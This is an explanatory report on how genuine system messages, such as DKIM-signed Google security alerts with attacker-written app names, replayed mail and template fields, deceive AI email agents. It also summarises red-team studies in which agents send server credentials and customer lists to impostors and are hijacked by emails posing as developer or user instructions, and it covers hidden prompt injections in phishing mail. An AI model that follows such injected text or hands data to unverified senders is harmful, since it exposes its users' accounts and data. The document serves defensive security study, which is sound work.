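# Genuine System Messages Used to Deceive AI Agents

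## What a genuine message proves and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read data and take actions for a user. For example, an agent can open the user's mailbox, find a thread and send a reply, whereas a chatbot only drafts the reply for the user to send. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses a similar definition, in which an agent is a system that pursues goals for a user using external tools.

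A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a mail search, a calendar or a payment form. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses tools. The program that runs the agent keeps a growing text, called the context, which begins with the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, followed by the user's request. The program sends the context to the model, which either answers or names a tool to call. If the model names a tool, the program runs it, adds the reply (the tool output) to the context and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model judges the task complete. In a mail search, the model therefore receives only text about the mailbox, and that text is in the same context as the user's request.

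Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and its latest version dates from July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A mail provider, for example, might run an MCP server that lists tools and describes each one. Under a draft of the MCP specification, an application should treat those descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it must get the user's consent before calling a tool. The protocol cannot enforce either rule, so the application's developers must do so. Trusting a mail server also does not make the messages it delivers trustworthy, because a server that works as intended accurately passes on whatever strangers have written to the user.

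That allows indirect prompt injection, an attack in which text placed in data an agent reads changes what the agent does. The attacker has no access to the agent or the user's instructions, and only has to write something the agent will read later, such as an email or a comment on a web page. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and one of them misleads it into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum attributes the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

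### Mail and accounts in December 2026

Agents with this kind of access are now consumer products. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a Dot that watches a connected inbox, checks whether a recent purchase has gone on sale, and asks before starting a price-match request. With permission, a Dot fills in saved logins, and in the United States it can pay at checkout once the user has approved the purchase. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so users can copy them in on scheduling threads. They connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement.

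Meta's rival agent, Muse, can send emails and make payments through other apps, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Muse can already have its own email address. In *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, Bell (2026) presents this as a way to give the agent particular messages without the whole inbox. That limits what the agent can leak, but it still has to interpret whatever those messages contain.

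Older, simpler connections also give an agent considerable access. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists functions that let ChatGPT search a Microsoft mailbox by sender, subject or date and read the full text of messages. With the right permissions, ChatGPT can also move and send mail in shared mailboxes and create or cancel events on shared calendars. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user can have ChatGPT ask before it reads or changes anything, or let it read without asking, depending on the account and the app.

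Some security practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads and answers mail has all three. In *Elevated Risk labels*, a help page on features that use the network, OpenAI concedes that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address prompt injection.

### Five questions about one message

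Much of what an agent reads, such as bank alerts, shop receipts and the error log of the user's own website, comes from systems that the user has good reason to trust. These are genuine artifacts, meaning messages or records that the named system produced. Warnings about prompt injection often describe an email from an unknown sender instead. Whether an agent should act on a genuine artifact depends on the answers to five separate questions.

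1. Which system emitted it?
2. Has anyone altered it since?
3. Who wrote each part of it?
4. Who is the intended recipient?
5. Is it true?

With a DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signature, a domain vouches for an email's body and chosen headers, so the receiving server can check which domain signed the message and whether the signed parts have changed. An official sender address is weaker evidence. It identifies the system that sent the message only if the receiving server has authenticated it, since otherwise anyone could have typed it.

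A valid signature doesn't prove that the company wrote or checked everything in a message. A company's mail system signs millions of messages, and nobody at the company reads what has been filled into a template's blanks. The signature covers a stranger's words just as it covers the company's own. It also remains valid if an unchanged copy reaches someone else's mailbox, and a signed message can contain the company's own mistakes.

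In an invented example, a town library lets its members start reading groups and invite one another. For each invitation, the library's software emails the invited member a greeting, a sentence of fixed text, the group's name and a link to the library's site. A stranger starts a group called "Library closed this Friday" and invites a member named Maria. Maria has asked her agent to plan her errands for the week, including returning some books on Friday. The agent reads the email and moves the trip to Thursday, even though the library is open on Friday as usual.

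The library's system sent this email, and nobody has altered it since. The signature is valid, and any check of the sender will pass. But the library didn't write all of the text. It wrote the template and its database supplied Maria's name, while the stranger wrote the name of the group. In a browser, Maria might see that name in a box under the heading "Group", which is a fair hint that some member chose it. An agent may not get the hint, because mail tools often pass on plain text (ChatGPT's Outlook app retrieves the plain-text body), and the signature doesn't show who wrote which part.

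Maria really is the intended recipient, since the library's software addressed the notice to her, though it did so at the stranger's request. The email contains two claims. It is true that a reading group of this name exists, and the library is in a position to know that. The claim that the library closes on Friday is false, and the library never made it. The message contained no command for the agent to obey or refuse, but the agent mistook the false claim for the library's own.

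Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how agents' actions can be traced, that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. The survey is about provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what it passed through. A full provenance record for Maria's notice would show that four of its words came from the stranger, but not that those words were false. Wang and colleagues note that deriving one text from another establishes its lineage but not whether it is correct.

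### Three ways a genuine artifact can mislead

The library notice is an example of the most common pattern, in which a genuine message contains text written by an outsider. Any service that lets outsiders fill in a field and then sends its contents to someone else can produce such a message. Calendar invitations work this way, and so do the error reports that outsiders have planted for coding agents to read. The system works as its designers intended, but the agent doesn't know that an outsider wrote that part of the message.

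Replay means sending a genuine message again, unchanged, to a recipient or in a setting it was not made for. Suppose the library emails the stranger to confirm that his loan now runs until March 20, and an exact copy of that email reaches Maria's agent. The library wrote the whole email, and everything in it is true of his loan. If the agent puts March 20 in Maria's calendar as the due date for her own books, its only mistake is about whom the email was meant for. Checking who wrote each phrase, however carefully, would not prevent that mistake.

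In the remaining pattern, text inside a genuine tool output imitates the output's structure. Tools use labels and punctuation to mark where one record ends and the next begins. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the mail service sets an email's identifier and sender, while an outsider controls the subject and body. If the outsider's text imitates the layout, a conventional program still reads one email with an odd body, but a language model may read two, the second apparently from someone the user knows. In the library's case, the stranger's description of his group would look to the agent like a separate announcement from the library.

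Checking who wrote a message is a less reliable defense against imitated structure than against the misleading group name. An agent misled by the group name never checked who wrote it, and would have got the right answer if it had. With imitated structure, an agent can check the announcement's author label and still get a false answer, because the stranger wrote the label too.

Choi and colleagues also distinguish false structure from the better-known form of indirect prompt injection, in which the model mistakes data for an instruction and drops the user's task for the attacker's. With false structure, the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data and continues the user's task using facts the attacker supplied. Defenses that only separate instructions from data therefore miss it. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, the tools and the outside services are all honest and work correctly,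 and false author details still get through.

The patterns can combine: someone can replay a genuine notice that already has a stranger's text in it.

### Judging by content and judging by channel

One way to protect an agent is to check the content of the messages it receives. Developers train models to recognize injected instructions and run separate classifiers that flag suspicious text. OpenAI does both. The Frontier Model Forum counts such classifiers as probabilistic controls, which lower an attacker's success rate but don't guarantee protection, and advises against relying on detection alone.

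Genuine artifacts are a hard case for detection, and better classifiers will not entirely solve the problem. A filter strict enough to stop "Library closed this Friday" when someone else writes it would also stop the library's real closure notices, because the words are the same.

The alternative is to judge a message by its channel, the route by which data reaches an agent, such as the user's own input, an authenticated tool, or a public web page. Each channel has a certain authority, meaning the right of a source to direct or permit an agent's action rather than only inform it. The user can tell the agent to go to the library, and the library's system can report Maria's due dates. Any member can type a group name, so the agent can use it to learn what the group is called but should not treat it as notice of a closure, however official it sounds. These rules don't depend on wording, so an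 attacker gains nothing by writing more persuasively.

Establishing a message's origin requires a record from outside the message. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software around the agent logs as it runs from links that the agent reports about its own work, and they rate the self-reports as the weakest. An author's name inside a block of text deserves at least as much suspicion. Even a logged record could have been altered. The tracing systems they compared are not reported to sign their logs or make tampering evident, so a reader can trust such a log only as far as the party that keeps it.

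Judging a message by its channel can also be too coarse. The Frontier Model Forum suggests, among other limits, that an agent might process email only from trusted senders. That would block the Forum's own example, a message from an unknown sender with hidden instructions. The library notice would still get through, because the library sends it even though an outsider wrote part of it. To tell the library's text from the outsider's, an agent needs to know which fields outsiders can fill, and that information is lost when a tool flattens the notice into a single block of text.

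Authority also does not settle questions of fact. Maria authorized a trip to the library, and a trip on Thursday was within that authorization. The false claim that the library was closed changed a detail of a permitted action, so no rule about who may give orders would have caught it. The agent would have had to treat the closure as a claim that needed support and check the library's published opening hours.

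Asking the user is the usual last resort, and Dots do it before every purchase. It helps less if the agent leaves out where its information came from. If the agent asks only "The library is closed on Friday, shall I move your trip to Thursday?", Maria would probably agree. She could catch the error if the agent also told her that it got the closure from the name of a reading group.

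## A phishing email that Google had signed (April 2025)

In April 2025 Nick Johnson, lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, a naming system for the Ethereum blockchain, published an email he had received from Google's usual no-reply address. The email said there was a subpoena for the contents of his Google account. The subpoena was fake, and the email was a phishing attempt to trick him into giving up his password. However, it had a valid Google signature and appeared in the same thread as his real security alerts, according to Daily Security Review's *Attackers Abuse Google OAuth in Sophisticated DKIM Replay Phishing Scheme*.

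The target was a person, not an AI agent, and no agent took part. The case matters for agents because the message passed the checks that mail systems use to establish a sender, and an agent that relied on those checks would have accepted it too. (Researchers have since tested how email agents judge a sender.)

The link in the email led to an imitation of a Google support portal, hosted on Google Sites, a free tool that lets anyone with a Google account publish a page at a google.com address. Abnormal AI's *Replay, Reuse, and Rob* (2025) describes how anyone who clicked to view the case or upload documents arrived at a copy of Google's sign-in page. Johnson said the only hint was the address, which began with "sites", while the address of Google's real sign-in page begins with "accounts". Other people received similar emails. A worried friend called the chief executive of EasyDMARC, an email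 security company, about one of them. The company first published its analysis, *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* (2025), on April 11, a few days before Johnson's posts.

### The stranger's words in Google's alert

When a user gives an outside app access to a Google account through OAuth, a standard that lets them do so without sharing a password, Google emails a security alert to the account's owner. The alert included the app's name, chosen by whoever registered the app. EasyDMARC found that Google would accept almost any text as the name. The attacker had entered a whole paragraph containing the false legal notice and a link.

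The alert went to an account that the attacker controlled, because the app had access to that account. He then used a forwarding service to send it, unchanged, to his targets. According to Malwarebytes' *All Gmail users at risk from clever replay attack*, he had also picked an address for his account that made the email look as if it were addressed to "me", so a reader in a hurry would not notice another person's address at the top.

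Google generated the alert, and nobody altered it. Google wrote the template, but the attacker wrote the app name and was the intended recipient. The alert correctly reported the one thing Google knew, that an app of that name had gained access to an account. The case combines two of the patterns from the library example: a stranger's text in a genuine notice and a genuine notice in the wrong mailbox.

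### What DKIM signs

The DKIM standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, 2011), specifies how a domain signs a message and how a receiver checks the signature.

1. The sending server puts the body into a standard form and computes its hash, a short value of fixed length that in practice changes whenever the text does. It writes the hash into a new header field, the signature field.
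2. It chooses which other header fields to protect, for example From, To, Subject and Date. It computes a second hash over those fields and over the signature field, which by now contains the body hash.
3. It signs the second hash with the domain's private key and adds the result to the signature field.
4. The receiving server reads from that field the name of the domain and a label, the selector, that identifies the key. It fetches the matching public key from the domain name system (DNS), recomputes both hashes and checks them against the signed values.

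The second hash covers the first, so a single signature protects both the body and the chosen headers. If someone changes one letter of the body in transit, the receiver computes a different body hash and the check fails.

A successful DKIM check identifies a domain that takes some responsibility for the message. The signing software treats the body as a string of bytes, so it handles a paragraph in the app-name slot the same way as the sentences around it. Crocker states that DKIM is not meant to give strong proof of authorship or contents, and warns that a signer can sign content "that is not true or valid".

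The DKIM signature also doesn't cover the address that mail servers use to deliver the message. Servers pass this "envelope" address to one another separately and ignore the To line, which is part of the message and which DKIM can cover. The two addresses often differ for legitimate reasons, as with blind copies, mailing lists and automatic forwarding. An exact copy of a signed message can therefore be sent to any mailbox and still verify.

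The signature may also keep verifying for a long time. DKIM doesn't require receivers to reject old signatures, and the check works as long as the domain keeps the public key in DNS. EasyDMARC advises high-risk domains to change keys at least every 30 days. The selector in Google's signature was 20230601, which looks like a date. If it is one, the key was almost two years old when the subpoena emails went out.

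### Why the alert passed SPF and DMARC as well

Mail providers usually combine DKIM with two other checks. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiver checks whether the connecting server is on the list for the domain in the envelope's return address. A message passes DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) if either SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches the one in the From line, which is the address a reader sees. The domain's owner can also publish how it would like receivers to handle mail that fails. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr, 2026) is the current standard and replaced the 2015 version in May 2026.

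EasyDMARC traced one of the subpoena emails through a chain of relays to a Gmail inbox, with these results:

| Check | Domain it passed for | Does it match the From line? |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The forwarding service, which had put its own return address on the envelope | No |
| DKIM, forwarder's signature | The forwarding service | No |
| DKIM, Google's signature | accounts.google.com | Yes |
| DMARC | accounts.google.com, on the strength of Google's DKIM signature | Yes |

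An email needs only one match to pass DMARC. The headers that Abnormal AI examined showed that Google had asked receivers to reject any mail that fails DMARC, the strictest setting, but this had no effect because the message passed. Abnormal AI, which sells a competing kind of filter, adds that a security tool built to detect failed authentication may rate such an email as more trustworthy than an ordinary one.

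### Whether anyone altered the body

In EasyDMARC's sample, Google's signature still verified at the last stop, so the recipient read the text that Google had signed. If the attacker had written a subpoena into an ordinary alert, the receiver's body hash would have differed from the one Google signed. *New Gmail Scam Uses Google's Own Tools to Steal Your Information*, from the American nonprofit Identity Theft Resource Center, is therefore wrong to describe the email as a legitimate message "altered to contain malicious content", which would mean that DKIM had missed a forgery.

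DKIM allows two kinds of change to a signed message. A signer can choose to ignore some differences in spacing, but this doesn't let anyone add a paragraph. A signer can also sign only the first part of the body, up to a stated length, so that mailing lists can add a footer. Crocker tells signers to be extremely wary of that option, since an attacker can append text that hides the original from the reader. EasyDMARC reports no length limit in Google's signature. It found one of about 52 kilobytes in the forwarding service's signature, but the DMARC result did not depend on that signature.

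Google eventually restricted what people can enter as an app name. This is further evidence that the text was in the email before Google signed it, since the restriction would have been pointless if the text had been added after signing.

Abnormal AI's report is confusing about whether the attackers altered the message. It says that they forwarded it unaltered, but also that they had to understand "how much leeway a signature provides for message modification". In the report's sample, Google's signature also failed a later check by Microsoft. Something in the signed part had probably changed by then. Abnormal AI doesn't identify the change, but mail systems sometimes modify messages in transit. Such a change can't explain the subpoena text, which Abnormal AI traces to the app name.

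### Whether "replay" is the right word

EasyDMARC, Abnormal AI and Malwarebytes all call the case a DKIM replay attack. But a member of EasyDMARC's staff said the core issue was that the attacker had got Google itself to produce the phishing email. For that reason, the staff member told a reader who asked under the company's article that ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), a protocol for passing earlier authentication results along a forwarding route, would not have helped. On this view, the forwarding was just delivery, and the staff member did not consider it forwarding in the traditional sense.

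In the standards documents, replay also involves many recipients. Crocker describes a spammer who obtains one signed message and resends it to a large number of people, and later drafts refer to very large volumes. Neither EasyDMARC nor Abnormal AI reports how many people received the subpoena emails, so it is unclear whether the emails fit that description. They were still a replay in the broader sense of the word, which sets no minimum number of recipients.

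The attack needed a weakness in the mail standards and another in Google's alert template. The choice of word matters mostly because "replay" suggests that the problem lies with the mail standards, while "template abuse" would suggest that it lies with Google. If Google had strictly limited app names, the attacker could only have forwarded a puzzling but fairly harmless alert about his own account. If the mail system had tied the alert to its first recipient, the false subpoena would have stayed in his mailbox.

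### Google's response and two similar cases

Google at first said the feature was working as intended, but after a review it acknowledged the risk and began work on a fix, according to vpnMentor's *Hackers Exploit Google OAuth for DKIM Verified Phishing Emails*. Google changed its position quickly. *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit* (Apostol, 2025) was already reporting the change on April 17.

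The fix took longer. In late May, EasyDMARC's staff wrote that Google had taken some measures but left gaps. In July, they reported that Google had limited what an app name can contain, so attackers could no longer insert text this way. In August, they added that other gaps might still allow similar abuse, but did not say what they were.

A limit on new app names doesn't affect alerts that Google has already signed. An attacker who had kept a copy of one could keep forwarding it until Google withdrew the signing key. On May 30, about six weeks after Johnson's posts, a second report, Abnormal AI's *Google DKIM Replay Attack Uses Legitimate Infrastructure for Legal Subpoena Phishing* (2025), described an email with the same false subpoena, also built on a message that Google had signed earlier. The report's date doesn't show when Google signed that message, so it may have been a leftover or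 a new one.

In March 2025, before the Google attack, attackers used PayPal's "gift address" feature to send phishing emails that also passed DKIM, vpnMentor reports. PayPal declined to comment. Both companies' features let a stranger fill in a field whose contents the company then sent out under its own name, though the features otherwise have little in common. Google closed off its field in a few months, but a large platform has many such fields, and most seem harmless until someone enters a paragraph in a field meant for a name.

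### The IETF's problem statement

Google engineers knew about the email part of the problem well before the subpoena emails. Two of them co-wrote *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

The draft is mainly about spam. Mail providers track the reputation of each signing domain and use it to decide what reaches the inbox. A spammer opens an account with a well-regarded provider, sends himself one message to get a valid signature, then sends copies of the signed message to thousands or millions of people. The copies get through because of the provider's reputation. Eventually the receivers' filters lower that reputation, and mail from the provider's honest customers starts going to spam folders. DKIM's designers had considered replay a hypothetical concern,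 but it was commonplace by 2023.

Replay is hard to detect because it looks like forwarding. When an old university address forwards mail to a private account, the forwarded message also has a valid signature, a different envelope address and an unfamiliar server in its route. Chuang and colleagues conclude that a single replayed message has no observable differences from a legitimate one, and that existing standards can neither detect nor prevent replay. EasyDMARC's staff told one reader in May 2025 that the number of servers a message has passed through is not a reliable signal, but told another in July that it was a good indicator, especially when the sending server doesn't belong to the original sender. Both answers are reasonable, because an unusual route is grounds for suspicion but plenty of wanted mail also takes one.

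Chuang and colleagues go through five possible remedies:

- **Signing the envelope address.** This would expose every replay, along with every ordinary forward, because forwarding changes the address.
- **Counting signatures.** A large provider could notice the same signature arriving many times, though mailing lists would set off the alarm too.
- **Removing signatures at delivery.** A message without a signature is useless for replay. An attacker who controls the mailbox's server would simply leave the signature in place.
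- **Shortening the life of keys or signatures.** Attackers work fast, and a key has to last long enough for slow but legitimate mail.
- **Signing at every hop.** Each server would name the next destination in a signature of its own. This ties a message to its route, but every system on the way has to take part.

IETF's *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (2023) says the last idea should be confined to uses where the parties have a strong reason to adopt it, because the time needed to change all of the world's mail servers is "essentially infinite". The draft lapsed in January 2024, shortly after the working group behind it closed, according to its history page.

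### DKIM2

DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM from engineers at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, is nonetheless based on signing at every hop. A DKIM working group is active again at the IETF and has taken up the proposal. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) is the current text.

Under DKIM2 the sending server signs the envelope as well as the message. Its signature records the return address and the recipient's address, and the receiving server checks that these match the ones used in the actual delivery. A forwarder to a new address has to add a signature of its own, made with a key for the domain that the previous signature named as the destination, and record the next recipient in it. The signatures form what the draft calls a chain of custody. If a mailing list changes the text, it also records how to undo the change, so that receivers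 can still check the original. Every signature has a time stamp, and a message that is too old no longer counts as fully verified. (The aim resembles that of single-use authorization for agents, where a user's approval covers one action and can't serve for another.)

This would have helped only partly against the subpoena email. Google's signature would have named the attacker's mailbox as the destination. If the attacker had forwarded the alert unchanged, Johnson's mail provider would have seen at once that it was meant for someone else. But according to EasyDMARC, the attacker had registered the domain to which Google sent the alert, so he could have published a key for it and added a valid forwarding signature. The provider would then have had signed evidence that a Google security alert had come through an unrelated domain, and it would have had to decide whether that was acceptable.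 Clayton and colleagues say the chain is meant to give receivers information for that decision.

Their other defense is to count copies. A forwarder that sends a message to several addresses must flag it, and a large provider can look for duplicates that arrive without the flag. They concede that counting doesn't help a system that receives only one copy, as would happen with an email aimed at one person. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025), an earlier paper on the reasons for the protocol, considered a flag for messages meant for a single recipient, such as authentication codes. A Google security alert would have been an obvious candidate. The specification once had a flag against forwarding a message to several people, but a later revision removed it.

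Older forwarding systems are another weak point because they will pass messages on without adding a signature. Gondwana and colleagues suggest that receivers track which addresses forward to them and accept mail from those addresses until enough software has changed to make strict rejection practical.

That is some way off. The latest revision of the specification, dated November 1, 2026, is still a working draft and will expire in May 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it. A companion draft on keys was last revised on November 2, according to Suped's *IETF publishes first working group draft for DKIM2 DNS records* (2026). The guide for operators, IETF's *DKIM2-BCP* (2026), has sections marked as unresolved, including what happens to DMARC. In August 2026 no major mailbox provider supported DKIM2, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*. Mailboxes, and the agents that read them,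 still depend on the older DKIM signature.

Even if everyone adopted DKIM2, it would not stop the part of the attack that uses the app name. Like DKIM, DKIM2 signs a stranger's words along with the company's own. If the company sends its notice straight to the victim, there is no suspicious route to detect, so the library's notice to Maria would still pass every check.

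## How email agents judge who sent a message

After a mail server checks a DKIM signature, it records the result in the message's headers. An email agent may not see that result, because its mail tool may pass on only the sender line, the subject and the text. The agent then has to judge the sender from the displayed name, the address, the links and the wording. Researchers have tested how well language models do this, but their tests don't show what an agent does with the server's result when it can see it.

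### Comparing the sender with the link

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) is the largest test, and it covers phishing detection. It tested 11 language models on whether an agent should follow the link in each of 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. Each model judged every email under 10 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before it sees any mail, for a total of 220,000 judgments. The phishing emails combined real malicious links from public feeds with text written by a Gemini model, and the legitimate emails were also synthetic. The models saw the sender, subject, body and full link addresses, but no SPF or DKIM results.

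How much phishing the models let through depended heavily on the system prompt. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when told to put security first, and 97% when told to work efficiently for a busy boss. With the security-first prompt, the models let through an average of 7% of phishing emails but also blocked 57% of legitimate ones.

Litvak then looked for a more precise instruction and settled on telling the model to rely mainly on whether the domains of the sender's address and the link match. They rarely match in ordinary phishing, but they matched in 98.4% of the benchmark's legitimate emails, so the comparison separates the two groups very well. GPT-4o-mini had blocked an average of 32.8% of phishing under six general prompts. With the new instruction, it blocked 93.7% of phishing and wrongly blocked only 3.8% of legitimate mail.

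An attacker can defeat a comparison of the sender's domain with the link's domain by registering one domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both. The benchmark included 73 phishing emails with matching domains. The table gives averages across the 11 models.

| Instruction to the model | Ordinary phishing blocked | Phishing with matching domains blocked | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
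| Decide whether the user should click | 54.9% | 81.2% | 23% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% | 57% |
| Compare sender and link domains | 84.6% | 43.1% | About 8% |

(The 8% combines separate rates for legitimate mail with and without matching domains.)

The ordinary phishing emails also differed from the 73 in other ways. For instance, many of their links led to well-known hosting platforms, chosen because models tend to trust them. It is therefore safer to compare the instructions on the same 73 emails. The models caught 81% of these with almost no guidance but 43% with the domain rule, so the rule led them to miss phishing emails they could otherwise recognize.

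Models varied widely in how far they followed the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 6.8% of the matching-domain emails and GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1%, while Qwen3 235B caught 94.5%, apparently because it kept weighing other clues. With only 73 emails, each figure is uncertain by 10 to 12 percentage points.

The models wrongly approved matching-domain emails 457 times under this rule, and in 281 of those cases they wrote enough to show a reason. Litvak reports that 98% of those explanations cited the matching domains. That figure is probably somewhat high, because it comes from a keyword search that counted words as general as "domain". In about a tenth of the explanations, the models mentioned something suspicious, such as an odd link path, but approved the email anyway because the domains matched. They had compared the domains correctly, but the attacker had arranged for them to match.

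### Legitimate mail that fails the comparison

Many legitimate emails link to another company's site, such as when a colleague shares a Google Docs file from a work address or a meeting invitation links to Zoom. Only 16 of the benchmark's legitimate emails were like this, and the models blocked them 54% of the time under the domain rule. Litvak wrote and tested 100 more. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89, although they had blocked just 3.8% and 1.1% of the benchmark's legitimate emails. Those low error rates were mostly due to the mix of emails in the benchmark. In an ordinary office, an agent with this rule would block many files shared by colleagues and accept email from a patient attacker with his own domain.

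A revised prompt kept the comparison but allowed models to block a matching email if something else looked wrong. Ten of the 11 models then caught more of the matching-domain phishing, but the share of legitimate mail they blocked varied widely. GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the phishing and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6%, which would make it useless as an assistant.

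Litvak concludes that there is a limit to what prompts alone can achieve, because a model can't tell from an email when someone registered a domain or whether the user has dealt with the sender before. This is plausible, but the supporting experiment is weak. It retested 10 emails that had already got past three models, using the same models and the same revised prompt. Most got through again (nine, nine and seven out of 10), as expected, since they were chosen because they had got through before.

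The study also assumes that a real mail system, which can supply SPF and DKIM results, would do at least as well. Its own findings give reason to doubt this, because a model that takes a matching link as proof of honesty might treat a valid DKIM signature the same way. An attacker who registers a domain can validly sign phishing emails sent from it. The domain rule would also have failed in the Google case, since the alert came from accounts.google.com and the link led to sites.google.com, and both belong to google.com.

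None of the 11 models tested is a current flagship. The study left out slower reasoning models on the grounds that developers would be unlikely to use them to sort mail, so its percentages may not hold for the agents people use now.

### A colleague's name on a stranger's address

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, tested an agent that could act on its mail instead of only classifying it. Varonis built the agent on the OpenClaw platform and gave it a Gmail inbox in a test company, filled with invented credentials, customer records and messages from colleagues. The underlying models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Varonis ran each scenario with generic instructions and with strict ones that told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

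| What the email asked for | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Server credentials, supposedly for the team lead | Agent sent them | Agent sent them |
| The week's customer list, supposedly for a colleague at home | Agent sent it | Agent sent it |
| Redeeming a gift card on a fake site | Agent opened the site and entered made-up credentials, then recognized the fraud | Agent refused |
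| Access for a fake timesheet app, through Google's real sign-in system | Agent stopped before consenting | Agent stopped before consenting |

The supposed team lead, "Dan", wrote from an outside Gmail account instead of his company address. The agent searched the mailbox, found cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins, and sent them to him. An authentication check would probably not have flagged the message, because it did come from Gmail. The agent needed to notice that Dan should not have been writing from a Gmail account.

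Varonis attributes the failure to urgency, since the email described a production emergency and the agent put solving it ahead of checking who was asking. Urgency can't be the whole explanation, because the request for the customer list was casual and the agent still handed over the details of 247 business customers under both sets of instructions.

The timesheet scenario is the closest to the Google case because it also used a genuine Google process to present an app that a stranger had registered. The agent looked up where the process would send it after sign-in, visited that site, found it suspicious and stopped. Varonis gave it only partial credit because visiting the site was a risk. So the same agent questioned a stranger's app presented through a genuine Google process, but accepted a colleague's name on an unfamiliar address.

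The test shows that these failures can happen with fairly recent models. However, the report doesn't give the number of runs or separate results for each model, so readers can't tell whether the agent sent the credentials every time or only once. It also says that adding email safety rules "measurably reduced compromise rates", but doesn't give the rates.

An earlier test, *Your AI Just Got Catphished* (2025), covered only the display name, which mail programs show beside the address and senders can set to anything. Researchers at ActiveFence, an AI security company, sent emails under an executive's name from an unrelated address and had AI assistants summarize them. The assistants presented the executive as the sender.

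ActiveFence says it got the same result every time across several models and mail connections, but it also mentions a few cases in which the model noticed the odd display name. The researchers got around this by adding an instruction to the email, which makes the exercise a test of prompt injection. They don't name the models or say how many trials they ran. They tested only summaries, and their example of an agent that changes a supplier's bank details on orders from someone posing as an executive is hypothetical.

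The company says the models don't validate the headers. But it also says the models saw the same short header that a person sees, so the server's authentication result may never have reached them. They did see the real address, and comparing it with the executive's usual address would have been enough to detect the impersonation. A summary that leaves out the address also keeps the user from making that comparison.

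An attacker can even pose as the agent's own user in an email. In *Control at Stake*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) sent agents emails whose text was written to look like both new instructions from the developer and a request from the user. They generated 1,404 agent setups from 63 apps, 12 models and 20 email services, and hijacked every one, after an average of 2.03 attempts. In a separate count of 1,920 attempts across the 12 models, 66.2% succeeded.

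The second figure better reflects how often a single email works, because a setup counted as hijacked after one success, however many failures came before it. The 1,404 setups are also far from independent, since many share an app or a model. Still, the attacker needed only the victim's email address. The emails were ordinary messages from a stranger and included no genuine notice. An agent that took its user's orders only through the user's own input would have had no reason to consider the claim.

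### Ignoring authentication and trusting it too much

In the display-name test and the two colleague scenarios, the agents believed a name without checking it against the address. In the domain-matching study, the models correctly did the check they were told to do, but took the result as proof that the sender meant well. Developers who correct one of these errors can easily cause the other.

Suppose a developer tells the agent that received "Dan's" email to trust only authenticated mail. The message still passes DMARC, because it comes from a real Gmail account and DMARC compares domains but ignores the display name. The agent now sends the credentials with more confidence than before. To use the result properly, it would have to recognize that DMARC confirmed only the gmail.com domain and that Dan writes from the company's domain, so the result is no evidence that Dan sent the message.

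With the Google alert, that reasoning would mislead the agent. The check correctly confirmed that the message came from accounts.google.com, the domain that sends Google's security alerts, but the false claim was in the app's name. Reading the authentication result carefully would therefore have protected an agent no better than ignoring it.

Litvak suggests letting agents look up a domain's age and giving them lists of approved senders. These checks would catch a newly registered domain, but they would miss a deceptive message sent from google.com, which is old and would be on most lists. Varonis suggests limiting which data an agent can reach according to who triggered the task, and requiring a person's approval before the agent sends credentials or writes to someone for the first time. The approval rule is more useful here because it can prevent damage even after the agent has misjudged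 the sender.

### Hidden instructions in real phishing mail

Attackers have begun to write emails for AI assistants as well as people. In July 2025, *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, described malicious prompts hidden inside harmless-looking emails. Barracuda reported another campaign on October 7, 2026, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). The email targeted the human reader with a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message. It also contained hidden text that could make an assistant's summary describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had ignored the message might go back and open it. Another real email, an invoice, contained a hidden instruction to add a false priority task for changing a supplier's payment details.

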